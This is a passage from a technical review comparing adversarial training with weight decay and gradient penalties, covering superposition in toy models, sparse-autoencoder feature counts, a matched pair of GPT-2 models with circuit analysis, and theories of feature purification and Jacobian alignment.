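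In this model, interference between features makes the reconstruction more sensitive to the input. The gradient of feature j's reconstruction with respect to the input is the vector of its overlaps. The typical length of that vector is at least √5, or about 2.2, compared with 1 if each feature had its own dimension. Ignoring the rectifier, the sum of squared entries that a Jacobian penalty penalizes equals the sum of the squared overlaps, so there is good reason to expect such a penalty to reduce superposition.

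Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as features per dimension, the sum of squared weights in W divided by 20. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Models trained on sparser data used more superposition and were more vulnerable to a one-step attack whose Euclidean length was 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability dipped once, where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other below zero, and the rectifier removes the error.

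They then trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack than ordinarily trained ones. In the one pair they examined closely, the ordinarily trained model had twice the average interference. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

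The measure is poor for comparing adversarial training with weight decay, because weight decay penalises the same sum of squares and so lowers the score by construction.

### Which features the toy model drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines which features disappear. It uses the same toy model, with data containing 30 strong features, whose values are multiplied by 6, and 70 weak features, whose values are multiplied by 0.2. The weak features stand in for non-robust ones. A feature counts as dropped if its column of W has a length below 0.01.

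The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent.

The result is clean partly because the data make it easy to choose between strong and weak features. At the highest sparsity, the attack's budget of 10% of the average input length is about 0.95, nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attack can therefore easily create or erase a weak feature but can hardly disturb a strong one. Elimadi notes that models can be sensitive to the ratio between the strong and weak amplitudes and that reconstructing inputs is very different from classifying images.

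Weight decay should also remove weak features and keep strong ones. If the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is added to the squared reconstruction error of a single feature, without a bias or interference, the best length of w is zero once λ exceeds four times the feature's mean square. At the highest sparsity, that threshold is 0.014 for a weak feature and 13 for a strong one, so a λ between them would remove only the weak feature. Interference would narrow this range but leave much of it. The toy result therefore explains how adversarial training could remove features, but it doesn't distinguish adversarial training from a penalty as simple as weight decay.

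### Counting features in image classifiers

Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of one layer. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them above zero, and reconstructs the vector from those few. Each entry in the list has a fixed direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers treat each entry as a feature.

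Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 and on three that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active entries, reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But a sparse autoencoder would also reconstruct the activations better if adversarial training made them vary in fewer directions, even if the number of features per dimension stayed the same. The networks also may not have been ResNet-18s, because the layer widths in the paper, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

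Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage, PGD raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD increase is consistent with an attack through interference, which should produce many small unwanted activations.

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count "effective features", which gives less weight to rarely used ones. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation in the sparse autoencoder, the count is

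F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition.

The experiments used PGD to train networks of different sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with different numbers of classes. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to twofold. With ten classes it reduced the number by up to 60%, most strongly in early layers. Increasing the network's capacity had the opposite effect to adding classes. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, but networks with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in late layers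 rose to as much as four times what it had been. The late gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one that is short of capacity prunes them. The claim about pruning is less certain, because a network with 8 hidden units may fail to learn a hard task under attack, which would also lower the feature count. They also report patterns they can't explain, such as counts that rise at a small budget and fall at a larger one. But the increases refute the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The increases are compatible with the ImageNet result, since classifying images into a thousand classes is a demanding task for a ResNet-18.

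Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also reduce the number of effective features without adversarial examples. Bereska and colleagues found that it cut the number by up to half on a synthetic task, but they did not measure robustness there.

### Weight decay and interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) varies an explicit penalty but includes no adversarially trained network. It examines the last layer of a classifier, where each class c has a known direction w_c and the logit is w_c·h. These directions are rows of the weight matrix, so no sparse autoencoder is needed to find them.

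Stevinson and colleagues started with an artificial task in which each input carries evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the prediction without also changing the right answer. When it had fewer units, so that the classes were represented in superposition, attacks succeeded. PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Superposition is thus enough to make a network vulnerable, although they stress that it need not be the only cause.

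A test in vision transformers measured how well the overlaps predict an attack's effect on the classes it isn't aimed at. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also lowers the logit for horse and raises the logit for ship. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the last hidden layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10.

Stevinson and colleagues then removed this bottleneck and varied weight decay instead. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of directions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create adversarial vulnerability. This experiment alone can't establish that, because the correlation measures what attacks look like, not how often they succeed. Liang and Huang did find that strong weight decay lowered robust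 accuracy in four convolutional networks, which is consistent with the warning.

Weight decay looked helpful in the toy model but looks harmful here because it can remove either features or dimensions. The toy model can lose its weak features, but a ten-class network has to keep ten class directions, so packing them into fewer dimensions increases their overlap. None of these studies measured how an input-gradient penalty affects the overlaps.

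### A matched pair of language models

The most carefully matched comparison is in a language model. Elimadi continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). All seven started from the same checkpoint and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. One continued with ordinary training. The other six combined the ordinary loss with the loss under a ten-step PGD attack, using three attack budgets and two weights on the attacked loss. This study is also a single-author preprint.

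Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the attack changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. It could move each vector by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. A moved vector generally doesn't match any actual token, so a model that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to adversarial text.

Four of the six adversarially trained models passed the check for gradient masking described earlier. The check was needed because a previous model, trained from scratch against a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-step one. Elimadi chose the most robust of the four for the main comparison. The attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary model. This means the attack typically divided the probability of the correct next token by 1.4 in the chosen model and by 5.2 in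 the ordinary one.

The main test was a name-identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". All seven models were right on at least 99.4% of 1,000 such prompts. Scores this close to the maximum can hide differences between models. On a second task, which involved choosing a later year, the ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, so only the first task compares models that perform about equally well.

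Sparse autoencoders with 12,288 entries, trained on the activations entering the eighth block, reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary model's. On the name task, the robust model had 26% fewer active features at the relevant positions (1,196 versus 1,612). Elimadi also estimated how much each feature contributed to the preference for the correct name. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total, compared with 343 in the ordinary one. The two models ranked the same way with three random seeds for the autoencoders.

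Fewer active features need not mean a simpler computation, so Elimadi measured circuits as well. The model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers form a graph with 32,491 connections, and a circuit is a subset of them. To test a circuit, one runs the model on a prompt but feeds every connection outside the circuit the value it would have on a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that survives:

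(circuit's score − swapped score) / (full model's score − swapped score).

Adding connections in order of estimated importance gave these values on 200 prompts.

| Connections kept | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

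The robust model's circuit is smaller than the ordinary model's only at high levels of faithfulness. With few connections, the ordinary model's circuit is more faithful, and both models reach 85% with 1,000 connections. To reach 90%, the robust model needs 1,000 connections and the ordinary model needs 4,000. To reach 95%, they need 2,000 and 16,000. All four models that passed the masking check showed this advantage at high faithfulness, as did a second pair trained on different text.

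The eightfold gap at 95% faithfulness shrinks to twofold if a model must stay above 95% rather than just reach it, because the robust model falls back to 0.92 at 4,000 connections and stays above 95% only from 8,000 onward. The gap at 90% is still fourfold by this stricter count, but it depends on the difference between 0.87 and 0.91 at 1,000 connections.

An arm trained with an explicit penalty would be easy to add to this setup. The penalty would act on the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and its strength could be set so that the ten-step attack raises the loss by the same 0.36. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth activation function, so it should avoid the optimisation trouble that rectifiers cause. The comparison should also include an arm trained with random noise on the embeddings.

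### The set of inputs assigned to a class

Other measures avoid the question of what counts as a feature. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all the images to which a network gives a certain class with more than 90% probability, and estimate how many dimensions this set fills. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%, and repeat this to collect many samples. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, the dimension is

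(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

which equals d when the variance is spread evenly over d directions.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. For an ordinary network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of one class have about 10. Across 18 published networks, the set had fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy, down to about 250 in the most robust. In those networks, some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like horses, dogs or deer, and the rest looked like noise.

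Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which nearly fills the space of images must pass close to every image, so robustness requires shrinking it. But the method itself produces part of the correlation. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to noise before it confidently classifies it as a cat, so its samples are still nearly the original noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. With a robust network, the search must travel further. The fixed 90% threshold adds to the difference, because robust networks give only 60 to 70% probability even to real images they classify correctly, so only unusually extreme inputs reach it. A network flattened by an input-gradient penalty should also require a longer search and would probably score lower than an ordinary one. Comparing it with adversarial training would require matching the two on robust accuracy and setting the threshold relative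 to each network's usual confidence.

### How far an attack moves the representation

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far an attack moves an image's representation, relative to the usual distance between two clean images. They trained 48 small networks on MNIST, three of them normally and each of the rest against one of three one-step attacks at one of five budgets. The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient. The first is the fast gradient sign method, the second limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the third changes the pixel with the largest gradient by the full budget and the others by proportionally less.

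Networks trained against the third attack lost the least accuracy when each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, but their representations moved the most on average across the three attacks. At the largest budget, only 30% of attacked images had their own clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that one defence can rank above another on robust accuracy but below it on the stability of its representations.

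As they acknowledge, the reversal depends on the choice of attack. At the same nominal budget, the third attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 points and the fast gradient sign method lowered it by 23.2, so the test was easier for networks trained against the third attack. Under the fast gradient sign method at the largest budget, accuracy loss and displacement rank the networks in the same order. Ordinary networks lost 85.6 points and had a displacement of 0.414, those trained against the third attack lost 72.1 points with a displacement of 0.300, and those trained against the fast gradient sign method lost 32.6 points with a displacement of 0.206. A comparison of penalised and adversarially trained networks could use the same displacement measure, provided both face the same attack and it is stronger than a single-step attack.

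## Theories of how adversarial training selects features

Experiments mostly compare networks after training has finished, whereas theoretical analysis can track the weights step by step and show why training keeps one feature and drops another, though only in small networks on artificial data. Two detailed theories describe how adversarial training changes features, but they differ on how large the change is. Neither includes a gradient penalty, so working out what they imply for one requires some extra calculation.

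### Models whose features cannot change

The most exact results concern linear models. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies a linear score trained with squared error under a Euclidean budget ε. As in the earlier linear case, the worst perturbation moves the score by ε‖w‖, so if r is the error on an example, the loss under attack is

(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

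The last term is weight decay. The middle term also shrinks the weights, but by an amount that depends on the current error. For Gaussian inputs with many dimensions, Sabelli shows that the loss evolves, up to constant factors, as in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and weight decay that adapt during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of least squares with one particular strength of weight decay. Weight decay can therefore replace adversarial training in this model, but the model has no hidden layer and so no features for either method to change.

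A neural network can be almost as limited. If it is very wide and its weights barely move during training, a first-order expansion in the weights describes it well:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇_θ f(θ₀, x).

In the neural tangent kernel model, the derivatives ∇_θ f(θ₀, x) act as the representation of x. For a given x, they are fixed by the starting weights θ₀, so training changes only how the network combines these features. Adversarial training and penalties can both reweight the features, but the model cannot show whether they would make a network learn different ones.

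Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that fixed features also limit robustness. They construct data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, yet a kernel model with fixed features misclassifies about half of the inputs or more under a very small attack. This holds whatever algorithm chose the weights, so no penalty could make the model robust. A two-layer network that learns its features withstands much larger perturbations after adversarial training.

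### Feature purification

In the main model of Allen-Zhu and Li, each input is a combination of a few hidden features plus noise:

x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + ξ.

The features M₁ to M_d are perpendicular directions of length 1. Only about k of their d coefficients are nonzero, where k is smaller than √d, and each nonzero coefficient has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with all d weights similar in size.

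A robust network for this task has a pair of hidden neurons for each feature, which together compute

ReLU(M_j·x − b) − ReLU(−M_j·x − b).

The threshold b is about half the smallest nonzero coefficient, so noise and small perturbations alone do not activate the pair. This network also fits the clean data, so the clean loss does not rule it out.

Ordinary training nearly finds it. Up to constants, the weights of a typical useful neuron end up as one feature plus a small amount of all the others:

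w ≈ M_j + (k/d) · (weighted sum of the other features).

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. It builds up because each gradient step moves a neuron in a direction that correlates with the label, and the weighted sum of all features correlates with the label by definition. Training adds the mixture even to a network that starts with pure features. Separately trained networks accumulate the same mixture, so the same perturbation fools them all.

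The mixture has little effect on clean data because each input contains only k of the d features, but an attacker can add or remove a little of every feature at once. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the ordinary network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training with the fast gradient method then gives almost perfect accuracy against every perturbation up to a Euclidean length slightly below 1/√k, while changing the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their length.

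The ordinary network's objective includes weight decay and a similar cubic term, so the theorem proves that a weight penalty fails in this model at the strength used, which Allen-Zhu and Li say they can vary. The theorem does not cover gradient penalties.

### One neuron with numbers

Suppose there are a million features, 200 of them present in each input, and every feature has a weight of 1 in the label. The neuron for the first feature has the weights

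w = M₁ + 0.0002 · (M₂ + M₃ + … + M₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀).

The mixture has length 0.2 and accounts for about 4% of the neuron's squared length. If an input contains the first feature and has 107 coefficients of +0.071 and 93 of −0.071, its label is +1. The neuron then receives 0.071 from its own feature and about 0.0002 from the mixture. With a threshold of 0.035, the pure parts of the 200 active neurons give the network an output of 0.50. The mixtures add 0.04, so they help slightly on clean data.

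An attacker subtracts 0.00002 of every feature, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.02. This lowers the neuron's activation by only 0.00002 through its own feature but by 0.004 through the mixture. The activations of all 200 active neurons fall by the same amount, so the output falls by 0.80, to −0.27, and the network makes an error. If the neurons were pure, the most damaging perturbation of this length would lower the output by 0.28 and leave the decision unchanged.

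The gradient of the output is the sum of the active neurons' weights. Its entry is 1.04 for each feature present in the input and 0.04 for each absent one. The mixtures in these weights all point the same way, so they add up, and the absent features account for 88% of the squared gradient.

Weight decay, (λ/2)‖w‖², pulls each coefficient toward zero in proportion to its size. A penalty on the output's gradient, (λ/2)‖∇f‖², pulls an active neuron's weights along −∇f. An attack of length ε moves the input to x − ε∇f/‖∇f‖. Training on that input also pulls the weights along −∇f, scaled by sε/‖∇f‖, where s is the slope of the loss under attack. The table compares the pulls on this neuron, for which ‖∇f‖ is 42.6.

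| Source of the pull | On its own feature (coefficient 1) | On each absent feature (coefficient 0.0002) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | λ | 0.0002λ |
| Gradient penalty | 1.04λ | 0.04λ |
| Attack of length ε | 0.024sε | 0.00094sε |

Weight decay shrinks the neuron's pure feature and the mixture by the same fraction. The gradient penalty and the attack both shrink the mixture, relative to its size, about 190 times as fast as they shrink the pure feature. The larger pull also acts on the other 199 features in the input, but those change from input to input. This is the earlier argument about off-manifold robustness in a model where every term can be computed.

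The calculation gives a good reason to expect a gradient penalty to purify features, but it isn't a proof. It covers only one moment in training and only perturbations too small to switch neurons on or off. The two pulls also differ in strength from input to input, because s is large where the attack succeeds. A penalty on the loss gradient would weaken as the network became more confident, as it did for the logistic unit.

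Weight decay fails because it penalizes the squared norm of the weights. An L1 penalty shrinks large and small weights at the same rate, so it would remove the mixture first if the features coincided with the input coordinates.

### Purification layer by layer

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They studied one layer at a time, because a neuron's weights before and after training are comparable only if its inputs keep their meaning:

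1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs.
2. Freeze the layers before the chosen one, and give that layer and all later ones new random weights.
3. Train the unfrozen layers on clean images for 50 epochs.
4. Train the same layers adversarially until robust accuracy matches that of step 1.

In line with the theory, most neurons kept similar weights from the end of step 3 to the end of step 4, as measured by cosine similarity, although these weights were very different from their random starting values. Images optimised to excite a neuron looked cleaner after the adversarial stage. One neuron that had responded to a car mixed with other patterns now responded to a car alone.

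After step 3, robust accuracy was still 0% even though the early layers were robust, so vulnerable later layers are enough to undo the protection.

The stopping rule in step 4 favours the theory. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped early because neurons can drift or even swap places in longer training, so the similarity depends partly on when training ends. The attack in these measurements also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel. This noise has a typical length of about 14, compared with 1 for the adversarial perturbation, and training with noise acts much like a gradient penalty. The similarity scores therefore don't show whether the noise or the adversarial perturbation purified the neurons. Pictures from networks trained with ordinary PGD, without added noise, also show purification, and stronger attacks produce more of it.

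Adversarial training seems to produce about the same robustness whether it starts from a cleanly trained network, as in the theory, or from random weights. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 46.0% and 45.7%, respectively.

### Strong features and dense features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, describe a larger change, in which adversarial training replaces one feature with another. Their images consist of patches, and each patch in an image of class y contains noise plus either the robust feature u_y with strength α or the non-robust feature v_y with strength β. Robust features are much stronger, but non-robust features appear in so many more patches that the sum of β³ over their patches far exceeds the sum of α³ over the robust features' patches. The attack can change each coordinate by up to about β, which is enough to erase v_y but not u_y.

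The two theories rest on different assumptions:

| | Feature purification | Strong and dense features |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two layers, rectifiers, fixed output weights, thresholds raised on a schedule | two-layer convolutional network, smoothed rectifiers, fixed output weights |
| Loss | logistic, two classes | cross-entropy, several classes |
| Attack in training | fast gradient method for the full guarantee | one gradient step that lowers the correct logit |
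| Start of adversarial training | cleanly trained network | small random weights |
| Penalty | weight decay and a cubic term | none |

Li and Li point out that a network can fit the clean data using only the u features or only the v features. They prove that ordinary training learns the v features and reaches high clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, while adversarial training learns the u features.

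The proof compares how fast a network learns robust and non-robust features. A filter for one class is written as A·u + B·v, where u is the robust feature and v is the non-robust one. In a simulation by Li and Li, each image has one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1. The smoothed rectifier is roughly cubic for small inputs, so early in training A grows at a rate proportional to 2³·A² = 8A² and B at a rate proportional to 15B². If both start at 0.01, A has only reached about 0.021 when B begins to grow sharply. The network then fits the data, and A stops growing because the loss is almost zero.

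Adversarial training starts the same way. Once B is large enough to affect the gradient noticeably, an attack with the simulation's budget of 1.2 erases v from all fifteen patches, and B stops growing. The attack can only weaken u from 2 to 0.8, so A keeps growing at 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its former rate and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, the switch came after about 150 epochs, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

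However, the stated robustness guarantee seems too strong. It covers every perturbation within the budget, including one that adds 1.2 of another class's robust feature to all sixteen patches. If each filter is a large multiple of its class's u, this gives the wrong class a logit nearly ten times that of the right one. The assumption that non-robust patches are numerous makes the problem worse, because the attacker has more patches to perturb. The training attack only lowers the correct logit, so it never produces such examples. The argument about which feature the network learns faster doesn't depend on this guarantee.

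The objective contains no penalty, so the theorems show only that adversarial training selects features that unpenalised training does not. The same numbers are some evidence of which features training with a penalty would select. The table shows the penalty for producing a logit of 1 with each feature alone, ignoring the curved part of the smoothed rectifier.

| Quantity penalised | Robust feature only | Non-robust feature only |
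|---|---|---|
| Length of the filter | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Euclidean norm of the logit's gradient | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| L1 norm of the logit's gradient | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Weight decay and a Euclidean gradient penalty favour the non-robust feature. An L1 gradient penalty, which matches the per-coordinate budget, always favours the robust one in this model, because the penalty per unit of logit is 1/α for the robust feature and 1/β for the non-robust one. The hundred-coordinate linear example showed a similar dependence on the norm. A gradient penalty on the wrong norm could therefore select fragile features when a matched one would not. Even with the matched penalty, training may not reach the solution that the penalty favours, because gradients are tiny when the filters are small, so B would probably still be ahead early in training.

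Li and Li also tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They rebuilt images from the representations of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and measured accuracy on both sets of images during training. Ordinary training mainly improved accuracy on images rebuilt from the ordinary network, while adversarial training improved accuracy on those rebuilt from the adversarially trained one. This fits the theory, but a network may simply do better on images made with a network trained the same way.

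The two theories predict different representations. If adversarial training only purifies neurons, the features of an ordinary network should remain almost unchanged, whereas the race theory predicts that it learns features that ordinary training barely uses. Adversarial training may also miss some features altogether. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) analyses data in which each class has two features but some examples contain only one, and finds that adversarial training is more likely than clean training to miss one entirely.

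### Why small weights can favour a steep network

Many networks may fit the same data, and a training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to find some of them rather than others. Once a ReLU network has fitted its data under the logistic loss, further training without a penalty tends toward solutions whose weights are small relative to their margin. These solutions satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping every margin at 1 or more.

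In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that this preference can make networks vulnerable. They describe datasets for which robust two-layer networks exist but every two-layer network satisfying those conditions is vulnerable to small Euclidean perturbations. Frei and colleagues obtained a related result for clustered data. As Li and Li summarise it, gradient training of two-layer ReLU networks leads to solutions that generalise well but are not robust.

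A small example shows how low norm and robustness can conflict. The training set has 100 perpendicular inputs of length 1, half in each class. One network has a single hidden neuron per class, whose weights are proportional to the sum of that class's inputs. Another has a hidden neuron for each training input, which responds only when the network's input overlaps with that training input by more than 0.5. Both networks output the required +1 or −1 on every training input.

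| | One neuron per class | One neuron per input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 28 | 447 |
| Slope at a training input | 7.1 | 2 |
| Shortest perturbation that can cause an error | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Weight decay strongly favours the network with one neuron per class. That network incurs a small penalty because its neurons share their weights among fifty inputs, but this also lets an attacker move along all fifty directions at once. A gradient penalty favours the other network, which is five times as robust.

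These theorems are therefore evidence against weight decay, which reinforces the preference that causes the problem, but not against gradient penalties. They are consistent with Liang and Huang's finding that strong weight decay lowered robust accuracy. The bias toward small norms is not always harmful. Li and Li cite a result for linear classifiers on a mixture of Gaussians, where ordinary and Euclidean adversarial training approach the same maximum-margin direction.

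### Jacobian alignment

A theory from May 2026 deals with a gradient penalty directly. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* starts from the fact that a rectifier network computes f(x) = Jx + b near an input x, where J is the Jacobian and b an offset. Suppose training limits the sum of the squared entries of J and b at every training input. Suppose also that the data are sparse, which here means that the network can change its loss on one example without affecting the others. The paper proves that the best network then has a Jacobian of the form

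J = c·xᵀ,

so every row is a multiple of the input itself.

The reason is similar to the earlier argument about slopes off the manifold. The part of a row of the Jacobian J that is perpendicular to the input x adds to the norm of J but not to Jx, so a Jacobian penalty removes it, while nothing in clean training does. This approximately describes the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li, which are nearly perpendicular to every clean input.

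Removing the perpendicular part makes the local linear model more robust. Let the gradient of the difference between two logits have length p along x and length q perpendicular to it. Without offsets, the linear decision boundary is at a distance of

p‖x‖ / √(p² + q²).

For an input of length 1 with p = 1, this is 0.32 when q = 3 and 1 when q = 0. A second theorem shows that an aligned Jacobian gives the greatest possible distance for the linear model, provided the offsets are bounded relative to the slopes.

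The real network can be much less robust than its linear model. A distance of ‖x‖ would mean the attacker has to erase the whole input, but the network's slope can change long before that, and an input of another class may be closer. If two inputs of length 1 belong to different classes and have a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are about 0.45 apart, so no classifier can protect both against perturbations larger than about 0.22. The guarantee also covers only Euclidean distance, and the hundred-coordinate example showed that a network with an aligned gradient can still be vulnerable to a per-coordinate attack.

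Alignment explains how a Jacobian penalty can make gradients resemble the input, but it explains little about which features a network would share between images. Under the sparsity assumption, each training input is almost its own template. In the paper's tests on a subset of MNIST, alignment fell as data augmentation increased, so the theory may describe small datasets better than large, heavily augmented ones. In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, alignment rose with capacity.

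The theorems do not analyse adversarial training. One experiment combines PGD adversarial training with both weight decay and Jacobian penalties of different strengths, on 1,000 MNIST images. The Jacobian's norm grew during training when the Jacobian penalty was weak, but went to zero when it was strong, and performance then dropped severely. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Jacobian penalty could have replaced adversarial training.
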